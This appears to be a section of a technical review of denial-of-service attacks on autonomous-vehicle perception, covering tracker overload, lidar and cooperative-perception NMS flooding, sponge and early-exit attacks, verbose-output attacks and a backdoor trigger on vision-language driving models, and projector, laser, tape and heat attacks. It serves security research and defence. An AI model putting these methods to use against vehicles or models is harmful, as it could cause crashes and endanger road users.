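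Trackers also cope well with a detector's mistakes. If a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output for a few frames, the tracker keeps predicting where the person should be. If a false object appears in a single frame, many trackers drop it unless it appears again. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that an attacker may have to fool the detector more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's results. That figure is for attacks that cause wrong results rather than slow ones, but it shows why a high success rate against a detector alone is weak evidence of how the vehicle will behave.

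The memory that lets a tracker ignore errors also makes it vulnerable to overload. Suppose a tracker is following four objects and the detector reports five boxes in the next frame:

1. The tracker predicts where each of its four objects should now be, usually by assuming that each has kept the same speed and direction.
2. It builds a table with four rows and five columns, and scores each of the 20 combinations by how well the predicted position fits the new box. Some trackers also compare appearance.
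3. It chooses the set of one-to-one matches with the best overall score.
4. It updates the position and speed of the four matched tracks, and opens a new track for the fifth box.
5. It retires any track that has gone without a match for too long. A common limit is 30 frames, or one second at 30 frames a second, because a pedestrian may have walked behind a van.

With T tracks and D detections, the table has T × D entries. Finding the best matches can take even more computation, growing in the worst case with the cube of the larger of T and D. Phantoms increase D immediately, and if the tracker opens tracks for them, they also increase T in later frames.

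Suppose a scene contains 10 real objects, so the table normally has 10 × 10 = 100 entries. An attacker adds 90 phantoms. In the first frame, the tracker compares 10 tracks with 100 detections, so the table has 1,000 entries. If every phantom becomes a track, the next table has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. If the second frame's phantoms appear in new places, they don't match the first set, so the tracker opens another 90 tracks and the third table has 190 × 100 = 19,000 entries. The workload keeps growing until old tracks expire as fast as new ones open, even though the number of detections per frame stays the same.

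### SlowTrack

In *SlowTrack* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues designed a two-stage attack around this process. In the first stage, the attacker divides the image into regions and makes phantoms appear in one region after another, keeping them in each just long enough for the tracker to accept them. Because each group is far from the previous one, the tracker opens new tracks instead of matching the phantoms to old ones. In the second, the attacker returns to each region shortly before its tracks expire and shows phantoms at the positions the tracker predicts. The tracker treats these as lost objects it has found again and keeps the tracks.

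An emission cap slows the growth in the number of tracks but doesn't stop it. If the detector can report at most 300 boxes a frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, the total can approach 300 × 30 = 9,000 tracks. The next table comparing tracks with boxes would then have 9,000 × 300 = 2.7 million entries, compared with 90,000 if the tracker kept phantoms for only one frame.

The attacker needs the detector's weights. Ma and colleagues do not assume that the attacker knows the tracker's exact settings, but their method for scheduling the phantoms takes two of them as inputs, the number of frames needed to confirm a track and the number before it expires. An attacker would have to know these values, guess them or hope that the manufacturer had kept the defaults. The attacker also has to change the pattern from frame to frame, which is harder than adding one fixed overlay.

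Ma and colleagues tested four combinations of detector and tracker on three desktop graphics cards. On average, the added time was 453.8 times the normal time for the tracking stage and 28.4 times for the whole perception pipeline. Amplification factors are usually calculated as total time divided by normal time, which would make each figure one higher. The pipeline figure is much smaller because tracking normally takes up only a small part of the total time.

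Individual results also differ widely from the averages. On driving video, the tracking increase ranged from about 92 for BoT-SORT to about 2,650 for FairMOT, two widely used trackers. With a simple tracker called SORT and a 2080 Ti card, the pipeline took 1,082 ms per frame under SlowTrack, 411 ms under Overload and 199 ms under *Phantom Sponges*. Its normal time works out at about 21 ms. When Ma and colleagues put SORT's delays into a driving simulator, most runs ended in a crash.

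Changing the detector's thresholds helped only a little. When Ma and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, the relative increase in the number of tracks fell from about 92 to 68. They also tried a visible patch instead of faint changes across the whole image. The pipeline slowdown rose to 82.3, because strong changes in a small area gave them better control over where the phantoms appeared. This test was also digital, and they say it is unclear whether SlowTrack would work in the physical world.

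A later test on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful relative of the Jetson NX, gives a better idea of the effect on a vehicle's own computer. Gu and colleagues report that, with the YOLOX-S detector and the ByteTrack tracker, SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. Tracking time grew by a factor of about 43, which is less than a tenth of the average in the original study, but tracking alone still took longer than four camera frames.

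SlowTrack would also have been easy to notice for a system that checked whether its tracks made sense. It cut a standard tracking score, which combines missed objects, false objects and mixed-up identities, from 57.19 to 1.08, where 100 is the best possible score. An attacker who uses the gentler version of *Phantom Sponges* can count to some extent on the real objects staying visible, but one who uses SlowTrack can't.

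### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors don't use NMS, so attacks on it can't slow them down. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give each object a single high-scoring box, which leaves no duplicates to remove. RT-DETR has 300 slots and learns to put each object in only one of them. All three detectors do the same amount of work whatever the scene contains.

The detections still go to a tracker, however. Gu and colleagues designed TrackFlood to test whether an attacker could overload that stage instead. The attack raises the confidence of as many slots as possible. It also favors phantoms that are far apart, because four phantoms a few pixels apart may merge into one track instead of creating four.

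The attack was tested on a Jetson AGX Orin, using recorded driving scenes and a separate universal perturbation for each detector. The detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal in every test, so any slowdown came from the tracker.

The size of that slowdown depended on the pattern's strength and the tracker. The next table gives the results for YOLOv10. Each cell shows how many times longer detection and tracking took together, followed by the share of frames that missed the 33 ms deadline. Pattern strength is the largest permitted change to any colour value, out of 255.

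| Tracker | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels | 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.02×, 0% | 1.47×, 0% | 2.59×, 0% | 6.90×, 62% |
| OC-SORT | 1.00×, 0% | 2.11×, 0% | 4.37×, 17% | 13.54×, 100% |
| DeepOCSORT | 1.00×, 0% | 2.12×, 0% | 4.41×, 30% | 13.15×, 100% |
| BoT-SORT | 1.01×, 7% | 1.14×, 12% | 1.51×, 70% | 3.30×, 100% |
| BoT-SORT without motion compensation | 1.02×, 0% | 1.57×, 0% | 2.95×, 0% | 8.21×, 95% |

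At 8 levels, the usual limit for an imperceptible change, the slowdown was modest, and most trackers met every deadline. Even OC-SORT, which took twice as long as usual, finished 99% of frames within 26 ms. Serious delays seem to start by 16 levels, where Gu and colleagues found that YOLO26 with OC-SORT missed 69% of its deadlines. They nevertheless say that severe slowdowns and sustained misses appear only at 32 levels, which they describe as a stress test.

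BoT-SORT is the exception at low strengths, mainly because of its motion compensation. Before matching any objects, it compares the new image with the previous one to work out how the camera has moved. This takes about 12 to 21 ms however many objects are present, which uses up most of the slack even without an attack. At 4 levels, the attack slowed the pipeline by only 1%. 7% of frames were late, but nearly all of them would probably have been late anyway. With RT-DETR, a slower detector, BoT-SORT missed 70% of its deadlines at the same strength.

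BoT-SORT has the smallest slowdown in the table at 8 levels, but it is the only tracker that missed deadlines. Its motion compensation takes a fixed amount of time, which makes the attack look weaker because the time the attack adds is a smaller share of the total. When Gu and colleagues gave BoT-SORT identical detections with and without motion compensation, the attack slowed tracking by a factor of 1.23 with it and 3.08 without it. A defender who chose a tracker by its slowdown factor alone would pick BoT-SORT, even though it was already missing deadlines.

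The slowdown also depends on how crowded the scene is. In one test at 8 levels on relatively busy scenes, the pattern for RT-DETR raised the average number of detections from 22.8 to 65.4 and more than doubled tracking time, from 3.06 to 6.80 ms. On a sparse clip in another test, tracking took only 6% longer. Even in the busy scenes, detection and tracking together took only 1.22 times as long as normal, because RT-DETR accounts for most of the running time. Repeat tests with the same nominal settings gave factors between 1.05 and 1.22, so small differences between detectors at this strength probably mean little.

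The phantoms accumulated, but far less than in SlowTrack. In a clip with YOLO26 and ByteTrack, the number of active tracks rose from about 4 to between 10 and 17, and tracking time rose from 0.8 ms to between 2.5 and 3.0 ms. One likely reason is that a fixed pattern tends to produce phantoms in the same places, so many of them match existing tracks. SlowTrack moves its phantoms to avoid this. Nobody appears to have tested SlowTrack's schedule on a detector without NMS, so the modest results at 8 levels may understate what a more flexible attacker could achieve.

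## Which other parts of the pipeline can be overloaded?

Lidar detectors and systems that share data between vehicles often use NMS too, so phantom boxes can slow them. Other attacks increase the computation done by networks that adjust how much they compute for each image, planners that generate text, and models whose workload depends on another model.

### Lidar

Each lidar scan produces a point cloud, a list of 3D positions with the strength of each reflection. The detector first sorts the points into a regular grid. Some detectors use a bird's-eye view and record which cells contain points. Others divide space into small blocks, called voxels, and process the points in each. A neural network then proposes 3D boxes, and the software filters them by confidence and runs NMS.

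*SlowLiDAR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies which of these steps depend on the scene. Sorting time grows in proportion to the number of points, so an attacker would have to add a conspicuous number of points to slow it down. The network's workload is generally fixed, as it is in camera detectors, so SlowLiDAR increases the number of proposals that reach NMS.

The attack either moves existing points slightly or adds up to 3% more. Like the camera attacks, it raises the confidence of weak proposals and keeps them small and far apart. This is harder with lidar than with images. Each bird's-eye cell is either occupied or empty, so moving a point slightly usually changes nothing and doesn't show the attacker which direction would help. Liu and colleagues replaced this on/off step with a smooth approximation while computing the attack. Most of the space around a vehicle is also empty,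 and a point added at random probably does little, so they tried 3,000 random positions in each of 30 rounds and started with the most influential.

They tested six detectors on KITTI, a public collection of recorded street scans. The table gives the total processing time as a multiple of the normal time, measured on an RTX 3090 Ti, a desktop graphics card.

| Detector | Grid | NMS software | Points moved | Points added |
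|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | Bird's-eye | Python | 86× | 49× |
| YOLO3D | Bird's-eye | Python | 328× | 96× |
| Complex-YOLO | Bird's-eye | Python | 138× | 37× |
| VoxelNet | Voxels | C++ | 3.9× | 2.9× |
| PointPillars | Voxels | C++ | 4.1× | 3.3× |
| SECOND | Voxels | Python with GPU acceleration | 5.2× | 3.7× |

The size of the slowdown seems to depend more on the NMS software than on the attack. All the very large slowdowns come from NMS written in plain Python, which is convenient for research but slow at long loops. A manufacturer would probably use compiled or GPU-accelerated code, so a factor of three to five is a better guide to the risk. The results are also only ratios, with no times in milliseconds. If a lidar delivers a scan every 100 ms, a fourfold slowdown makes the detector miss its deadline only if it normally takes more than 25 ms.

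SlowLiDAR assumes a white-box attacker who can rewrite the lidar data before it reaches the detector. As with camera frames, someone with that access could probably drop the scan instead, and someone outside the vehicle might find it easier to jam the lidar. Liu and colleagues simulated some physical limits but did not test the attack with real lasers. Random errors of 1 cm in the points' positions removed less than 13% of the proposals. Accounting for the fixed directions in which a lidar fires had a larger effect, cutting the relative increase in PointPillars' proposals from 166 to 90.

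The attack also transfers poorly between detectors. Moving points to attack PIXOR added only 1.7 times the normal number of proposals on VoxelNet, compared with 48 times when the attack was computed for VoxelNet itself. The attack could do little to detectors that work directly on the points, without a grid, because most of them already generate thousands of proposals for every scan and then apply a fairly low limit.

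### Perception shared between vehicles

Cooperative perception lets a car detect a pedestrian whom only another car can see. In many recent systems, vehicles send each other features, which are grids of numbers that the first part of a neural network computes from a lidar scan. Raw scans, at about 4 MB each, would overload the radio link, while finished detections are small but leave out detail that might help the receiver. The receiving car aligns the shared features with its own, merges them, and runs the rest of the detector on the result.

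In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for a stage that a single malicious car could slow down. Merging takes more work as the number of cars grows, but exploiting that would require many malicious cars. Jamming the radio would only make the victim fall back on its own sensors. That left NMS, which runs on the merged features, so it depends partly on what other cars send.

The attacker controls one car in the group and knows the victim's model in full. The attacker alters the features this car transmits so that the victim's detector produces many plausible, well-separated boxes.

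Timing is harder because the attacker has only the victim's previous features when it prepares its next message. It therefore shifts them to account for how far both cars have moved. With the Where2comm algorithm, this adjustment raised the added delay from 0.7 to 48 times the normal processing time, but with CoAlign, the attack worked slightly better without this adjustment.

The next table shows the average processing time per frame, first on the computer from a test vehicle, which has an RTX 2080 Super, and then on a faster RTX 4090. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a frame took more than 1.5 seconds to process.

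| Algorithm | Vehicle's computer, normal | Vehicle's computer, attacked | Success | RTX 4090, attacked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 39 ms | 2.98 s | 99.6% | 1.29 s | 1% |
| CoAlign | 50 ms | 4.08 s | 100% | 1.73 s | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 42 ms | 1.01 s | 15% | 0.48 s | 0% |
| Where2comm | 51 ms | 2.25 s | 97% | 1.04 s | 0.6% |

The paper's main claim is a slowdown of more than 90 times, to over 3 seconds a frame, with 100% success. Only CoAlign on the vehicle's computer reaches all three figures. However, 1.5 seconds is a lenient limit for a system that receives a lidar scan every 100 ms. Even the weakest result in the table, 0.48 seconds, would make the output almost five scans old.

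Surprisingly few boxes are involved. CoAlign produced about 1,600 proposals under attack, and the software's default settings pass at most 1,000 to NMS. In the *Overload* tests, a small Jetson NX processed 24,000 camera boxes in under 220 ms. Overlaps between rotated 3D boxes are slower to calculate, but the gap is so large that inefficient research software probably causes much of the delay. A production system with faster NMS might slow down far less.

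The "real-world vehicle testbed" used a real computer, but Wang and colleagues fed it recorded data from a driving simulator and emulated both the sensors and the radio messages. They report no driving test. They say the attacker can compute its changes in real time, at 50 ms per iteration. The attack uses 10 optimisation steps, so if each step counts as an iteration, one message would take half a second to prepare.

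The defence ROBOSAC runs perception repeatedly with different groups of cars to find out which car is sending false data. It restored most of the detector's accuracy but made the delay worse, because every check ran the slowed pipeline again. With AttFusion on the RTX 4090, the added delay rose from 81 to 778 times the normal processing time. A car that also runs its own detector separately could ignore a late cooperative result, but it would miss anything only the other cars could see.

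### Sponge examples and energy

All the attacks described so far leave the neural network's own workload unchanged. The idea of increasing that workload goes back to sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2021. These inputs increased the energy use and running time of language models by about 30 times in many cases. They also raised an online translator's response time from 1 ms to 6 seconds, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues.

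Sponge examples mainly affect language models by making them process or generate more tokens. They also leave fewer zeros in the network for specialised chips to skip, which *Phantom Sponges* tried to exploit before it targeted NMS. Only this second effect works on an ordinary image classifier, because the image size and the number of calculations are fixed, but ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros.

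Gu and colleagues cite a later study that could not reproduce the original results and found at most about 3% extra energy use on the image classifiers it tested. If a drone's computer used a tenth of the drone's power, all of it on the classifier, that increase would shorten a 30-minute flight by only about five seconds. Tampering with the training data, known as sponge poisoning, can have a larger effect.

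Spiking neural networks are more exposed, because they compute only when a signal arrives. Some low-power systems pair them with event cameras, which report changes in brightness instead of full frames. An attack by Gu and colleagues increased the number of internal operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times when it computed changes separately for each input, but only by 1.09 to 1.24 times when it used one fixed pattern. The energy figures for this attack are estimates, not measurements on a chip.

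### Networks that vary their own effort

Some networks save time by doing less work on easy images. An early-exit network can stop at several points. After the first few layers, a small classifier makes a prediction, and if its confidence is high enough, the network returns that prediction and skips the remaining layers. Token pruning saves work in transformers, which divide an image into patches called tokens, by dropping patches that seem unimportant, such as empty sky.

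An attacker can make an easy image look hard by keeping the network's confidence low at every exit, or by making every patch seem important. DeSparsify, an attack on token pruning, increased the number of calculations by 44% to 100% without changing the network's answer. SlowFormer had a similar effect with a fixed adversarial patch that covered as little as 2% of the image.

These attacks can take away the computation saved, but they can't normally make the network do more work than a full run. Suppose 80% of images leave a network after a quarter of the work, and the rest need all of it. The average work per image is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 of a full run, so an attack that forces every image through the whole network raises the average by a factor of 2.5. The system would miss no deadlines if its designer had allowed enough time for a full run on every frame, but it might miss many if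 the spare time had been given to other tasks.

The slowdown caused by DeepSloth, an attack on early exits, depends heavily on the normal response time. In one test, the first part of the network ran on a small device and the rest on a remote server. The attack sent at least 96% of images to the server and raised the average response time to about 11 ms on two sets of images. That was about 22 times the normal 0.5 ms on the easier set, but only about 1.5 times the normal 7.4 ms on the harder one. DeepSloth also reduced accuracy by 75 to 99% in white-box tests, so checking the network's answers could reveal the attack.

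Sending hard images to a server creates another problem, because many users may share it. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a small model on the device classifies each image first. If its two most likely answers have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the margin between them is 0.85, which is above the system's threshold of 0.72, so the device answers itself. If an attacker changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.15, the top answer stays the same but the margin falls to 0.65, and the device sends the image to the server.

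A white-box attacker who changed pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255 raised the share of images sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. The attack was weaker but still worked when the attacker knew less. A pattern computed on a different model reached 69.4%, and a single pattern for all images reached 78.75%. An attacker who saw only whether each image went to the server reached 88.5% by trying up to 30 random patterns per image. Gu and colleagues suggest that response times could reveal where an image went, since the device took 1.3 ms and the server 27.4 ms, but they did not test this over a real network.

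The load on the server is

λ = Λ[(1 − φ)q + φq′]

where Λ is the total number of images per second, φ is the attacker's share of them, and q and q′ are the proportions of normal and attacked images that go to the server. In their example, users submit 50 images a second and the server can process 36.5. Normally it receives 50 × 0.46 = 23. If half of all images come from attackers, it receives 25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5, which is exactly its capacity, and a queue builds up. The response time that 99% of ordinary users' server requests stay within rose to between 1.6 and 1.7 seconds. That was 2.26 to 12.8 times the normal figure, depending on how evenly the images arrived.

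The attackers submit only their own altered images, at a normal rate, but they delay everyone else's requests. They must supply half the traffic, and slowing a server with more spare capacity would take a larger attack. Gu and colleagues simulated the queue, left out network delays and used small photographs from a standard classification test. A drone or delivery robot that sends difficult images to a shared server might face this risk, but a car shouldn't depend on such a server for braking.

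### Planners that generate text

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and produces text, to describe the scene and decide what to do. These models generate one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. The delay is roughly

delay = time to process the input + number of tokens × time per token

If processing the input takes 0.2 seconds and each output token takes 20 ms, a 50-token answer arrives after 1.2 seconds and a 500-token answer after 10.2 seconds. The model stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. An attacker therefore tries to make the end marker unlikely, and the operator's limit caps the delay. This attack doesn't work on a planner that always outputs a fixed number of positions and no free text, because the attacker can't make its output longer.

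Much of the evidence comes from general models that describe pictures or answer questions. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that the Verbose Images attack made answers about eight times longer on average across four such models and raised response times by a factor of 2 to 24, depending on the model. VLMInferSlow needed no knowledge of the model's internals but had a much smaller effect, lengthening answers by at most 128% and delays by at most 115%. VidDoS used one fixed patch on three models that take video, and increased the number of tokens more than 205-fold and the delay more than 15-fold. An attacker could prepare this patch in advance, as with other fixed patterns.

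Gu and colleagues describe an attack that measurably increased the response delay of driving models. The attacker tampers with the model during training so that a certain pattern of reflections in the camera image makes it write an abnormally long answer. The pattern looks like an ordinary reflection on glass. The result shows that a driving model can be trained to respond slowly to a trigger, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker without access to training could slow down an untampered model.

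An attack can also stop a robot without slowing its software. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. In tests of FreezeVLA on three such models, a single altered image made the robot ignore later instructions 76.2% of the time on average. Like Semantic-DoS, this attack stops the robot with no measured increase in computation, so a monitor that checks only response times might not detect it.

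### One model that creates work for another

A perception system may run several models in sequence, where the first model's output determines how much work the others do. A detector might pass every traffic sign to a model that reads it, and every pedestrian to a larger model that estimates their posture. The total computation is the sum, over all the models, of the computation per run multiplied by the number of runs.

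Suppose the detector takes 10 units of compute, reading a sign takes 2 and estimating a posture takes 20. A scene with two signs and one pedestrian takes 10 + 4 + 20 = 34 units. An attacker who adds 100 phantom signs raises this to 234, a factor of about 7. If the phantoms look like pedestrians instead, the total is 2,034, a factor of about 60. A phantom's class matters little in ordinary NMS attacks, but it matters here because it determines which model runs on the phantom.

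*AESOP* (2026) exploits this choice. It ranks the possible routes through a system by vulnerability, then alters the input to send as much work as possible down one that requires a lot of computation. With the same inputs and limits on changes, this increased the number of calculations by up to 2,407 times, compared with 117 times for the strongest attack on a single model. Processing time rose by up to 419 times. With only partial knowledge of the models, calculations increased by up to 58 times and processing time by up to 17 times.

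It is unclear how far these figures apply to vehicles. In a version of the test meant to resemble a production system, the models normally processed only 0.578 inputs a second, or one every 1.7 seconds. A vehicle's camera delivers about 50 frames in that time. That version also limited its queues and filtered out low-confidence results, but according to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the operator still had to choose between letting the rate fall to 0.006 inputs a second and losing 96.7% of the data.

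Tracking is an example closer to driving. Some versions of BoT-SORT run an extra network on every detected box to describe the object's appearance, which helps the tracker recognise it later. Gu and colleagues report a SlowTrack test on one of these versions. Tracking took 10.94 seconds even though a defence limited the number of objects the tracker had to match, and the appearance network accounted for about 10.85 of those seconds.

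## What can an attacker do from outside with light, sound or radio?

An attacker outside the vehicle can project patterns that overload perception with phantom objects, or can blind, jam or disturb a sensor so that no usable data arrives. Researchers have tested the projection attacks from a few metres away, in car parks and on quiet streets. Attacks that cut off sensor data have worked from farther away and, in one lidar experiment, on a car moving at 60 km/h.

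### Phantom objects projected onto walls

Both physical attacks on perception that Gu and colleagues list use a projector. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea behind their earlier attack, SlowTrack, to the small part of the view that a projector lights. SlowTrack divides the whole image into regions, but dividing only the lit part would leave room for few phantoms in each region.

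SlowPerception uses the whole lit area every time and changes the shape of the phantoms instead. One pattern produces wide, flat boxes, and the next produces tall, narrow ones. The tracker can't match a tall box to a wide track, so it opens a new track in the same place. The patterns run as a looping video, and each shape returns before its old tracks expire.

At any moment, most of these tracks have no matching detection, so the tracker doesn't report them to the planner. In a digital test, the SORT tracker reported about 4 objects on average under SlowPerception and 13 under SlowTrack's schedule, although it held about 2,400 tracks in memory in both cases. If the planner received phantom objects all around the car, the car would probably stop, so unreported tracks suit an attacker who wants it to keep driving.

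For the physical test, Ma and colleagues used a roughly $500 projector in two car-park scenes, a U-turn and a left turn. They filmed each scene from the viewpoint of a car driving, slowing and turning, and timed the perception software on three desktop computers. They report that the software took an average of 2.5 s per frame, although their individual results average closer to 2.4 s.

Times varied widely around this average, depending on the tracker. BoostTrack+, which runs an appearance network on every box, took 3.7 to 5.7 s per frame, while SORT took 1.3 to 1.7 s and OC-SORT 0.8 to 1.1 s. NMS took only about 2 ms, close to its normal time, so the projected patterns slowed almost only the tracker. When Ma and colleagues projected *Phantom Sponges* and SlowTrack in the same scenes, the averages were 0.25 and 0.28 s.

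The attacker needs the detector's weights but not the tracker's. Patterns computed on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 together slowed both models, but YOLOv3, the only detector left out of the calculation, still finished each frame in 25 ms. These results don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that the attack works on unknown detectors if the attacker computes the patterns on several models at once.

DetStorm, the projector attack by Muller and colleagues, adapts to the scene while it runs. The attacker's camera films the surroundings, and software classifies the surfaces in the picture into 119 types. It uses the result to choose from the library of prepared patterns. An ordinary gaming laptop updated the projected image about 29 times a second.

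Muller and colleagues carried out 34 attacks in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daytime, at distances of up to 8 metres. Their test car recorded the scenes with its own camera as it drove forward, turned, parked and reversed. They later replayed the recordings with the car stationary and timed the software on five graphics processors.

| Processor | Normal time | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
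|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, a small robotics computer | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2, a faster robotics computer | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti, the test car's own processor | 0.062 s | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3070, a newer desktop card | 0.035 s | 0.175 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080, a newer desktop card | 0.013 s | 0.175 s | 0.56 s |

The widely quoted maximum of 8.1 s comes from the Jetson Nano, which poorly represents a car's computer because its normal time of 0.13 s already exceeds the 0.1 s that Muller and colleagues treat as the safe limit for an autonomous vehicle. The 3 s maximum on the car's own processor better indicates the risk to a car, while the Nano's result is more relevant to a small robot or drone. The normal times come from public driving recordings, which only roughly match the scenes under attack.

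The two projects' results differ on what determines the delay. In SlowPerception, the slowest of the three computers took at most about 1.5 times as long as the fastest with the same tracker, probably because much of the tracking ran on the main processor. In DetStorm, the average delay was ten times longer on the RTX 2080 Ti than on the RTX 3080, which Muller and colleagues attribute to how efficiently each card accesses memory. They also found that NMS took 41% of the total time and tracking took 42%. A defender can't assume from either result that making one component faster will remove the problem.

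DetStorm depends even more on knowing the detector. Patterns computed for YOLOv5s caused no slowdown on any other model that Muller and colleagues tried, including larger and smaller versions of YOLOv5. But 63% of the transferred patterns suppressed real objects and their tracks, and another 16% created up to five phantom objects. An attacker who guesses the wrong detector may therefore fail to slow the car's perception but still hide a pedestrian from it.

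### What was physical and what wasn't

In their survey, Gu and colleagues record how an attack reaches a system separately from where researchers measure its effect. They list both projector attacks, DetStorm and SlowPerception, as physically delivered. They report that researchers measured DetStorm's timing on target hardware and SlowPerception's effects in a driving simulator.

Both projects used real light, real walls and a real camera, and measured real computing time. But neither used the delayed results to control a real moving car. Ma and colleagues produced their collisions by adding the measured delay to a simulated vehicle, and Muller and colleagues also simulated their crashes.

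A replayed recording can give the software every frame in order, however long each one takes, but a live system that takes 2 s to process one frame receives about 60 new ones in the meantime. If it drops them, it processes only an occasional pattern from the attacker's sequence, and tracks should build up more slowly. If it queues them, the attack may keep its full strength, and the results fall further behind. The published delays are therefore more likely to hold for a system that queues frames.

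### Daylight, surfaces and speed

A projector can only add light, so its pattern fades as the surroundings get brighter. A 3,000-lumen classroom projector lighting 6 square metres of wall adds about 500 lux, which is plenty in a dim car park. Direct sunlight delivers around 100,000 lux, so the same pattern would change the wall's brightness by about half a percent. A smaller lit area makes the pattern brighter but leaves less room for phantoms.

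DetStorm's patterns had to be much brighter than their surroundings. At their brightest points, they exceeded the surroundings by 81% on average, and by 69% at night. Muller and colleagues succeeded in daytime, but they report the day and night delays together, so the effect of daylight on the delays is unknown. Their daytime successes probably depended on shade or cloud. SlowPerception's second scene was about twice as bright as its first, but the delays there were roughly 10% longer. Both scenes were in car parks, so we can infer little about strong sunlight from the difference.

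The attacker also needs a large area of wall in view. Muller and colleagues found that the delay doesn't grow much unless usable surfaces fill at least half of the camera's view. The number of phantoms reached a fifth of its maximum when 82% of the view was usable, and half when 97% was. An underground car park or a narrow street offers far more surface than an open road, where sky fills much of the view.

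A projected pattern can fail when the camera is too close. With the projector 3 metres from a flat wall, a camera facing straight at the wall from 1 metre away detected no additional objects. At that distance, it recorded the projector's imperfections, and at some angles the whole pattern didn't fit in its view. From 3 metres, the pattern produced about six times the normal number of detected objects at most angles. The effect at long range is unknown because nobody has reported a test beyond 8 metres.

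The faster the car moves, the less time the attack has to work. At 10 km/h, a typical speed in a car park, a car covers 8 metres in 2.9 s, or about 86 camera frames. At 50 km/h, the same distance takes under 0.6 s, or 17 frames, so the tracker would have little time to accumulate phantoms before the wall left the camera's view. An attacker can avoid this by mounting the projector on another vehicle and driving alongside, as both projects propose, but then the surfaces it shines on change constantly. The evidence therefore fits a car parking in a garage much better than a car on a main road.

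### Blinded, covered and altered cameras

Each pixel in a camera collects charge in proportion to the light that reaches it until it is full, after which it records only white and detail is lost. A strong light aimed at the lens also scatters inside it, which washes out parts of the picture far from the light. If the camera responds by shortening its exposure, dark areas, such as a pedestrian in shadow, become even darker.

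In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu blinded real cameras with bright LEDs and lasers, and a laser held close to one camera damaged it permanently. An attacker has to keep the beam on a small lens, which is much easier with a parked car than with a moving one. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues point out in *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) that earlier laser attacks, which create misleading patterns in camera images, needed constant adjustment and were hard to use in real time.

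Newer cameras are harder to blind because they combine short and long exposures of the same scene. The short exposure preserves detail around a headlight or the low sun, and the long one preserves detail in shadow. This helps against moderate glare, but a beam that saturates the pixels even in the shortest exposure will still blind the camera. Several cameras with overlapping views protect better because an attacker must blind all of them at once.

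An attacker can cover a camera lens without optical equipment, and no exposure setting can compensate. Lenses also get dirty or fully covered in ordinary use, so designers have reason to check for this even if they don't expect an attack.

An attacker can also leave the camera working but change the light before it enters the lens. A group from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" at VehicleSec 2026, a vehicle security conference. According to Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, the attacker places a specific tape over the camera or lidar, which requires physical contact, but both sensors are within reach from outside the car. The name suggests that the tape shifts the apparent position of what the sensor sees, which would make it an integrity attack. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang et al., 2026) studies scratches on the lens, which also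 act at the camera and need no pattern in the scene.

Tape and scratches travel with the car, so they don't have the projector's problems with distance and speed. No one has shown that tape, scratches or the lens sticker that Xia and colleagues proposed for Groundswell can overload a detector.

### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, which lets vehicles and drones find people in darkness or fog. Companies including Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via have added them to their self-driving vehicles. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) describes three ways to disturb these cameras with an ordinary heat lamp or heat emitter.

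One way to attack a thermal camera is to widen the range of temperatures in the scene, which reduces the contrast between a pedestrian and the background. The camera's raw image has at least 16,000 brightness levels, but its software usually reduces them to 256 for the detector. Suppose the software spreads those 256 levels evenly over a scene with a 40 °C range, and a pedestrian is 5 °C warmer than the background. The pedestrian then differs from the background by 32 levels. If an attacker adds an object that stretches the range to 200 °C, the difference falls to about 6.

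Thermal cameras normally avoid this by giving more of the available levels to the most common temperatures. The widely used method, plateau equalisation, limits the weight of any one temperature and redistributes the excess. When a scene already contains many different temperatures, none exceeds the limit, so the camera has nothing to redistribute and spreads the levels nearly evenly. An attacker who adds a heat source to such a scene can make a pedestrian fade into the background.

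Another attack exploits the camera's regular recalibration. Thermal cameras drift as they warm up, so many correct their pixels every 2 to 5 minutes. A heat source that stays in view during the correction, for example while a car waits at traffic lights, can leave a false shape in the image that appears minutes after the source has gone. The remaining attack makes heat reflect inside the lens, producing a flare that the detector mistakes for an object.

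Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three cameras, including models used on drones and vehicles, and drove at up to 40 km/h. The detector missed pedestrians up to 100% of the time, and attempts to make it report false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. On recorded thermal images, the loss of contrast cut the standard accuracy score for pedestrians by up to 50%. Accuracy still fell by 45% when the thermal images were combined with images from an ordinary camera.

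The attacker needs the camera's data sheet and perhaps a similar camera to practise on, but no knowledge of the detector. The heat is invisible, and people more than about a metre away don't notice it. Of all the outside attacks, this one probably best combines low cost and low visibility with testing on a moving vehicle.

Except for washing out the whole image, these effects are closer to deception than to denial. Electromagnetic interference is a more direct form of denial, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to interrupt data from a thermal sensor.

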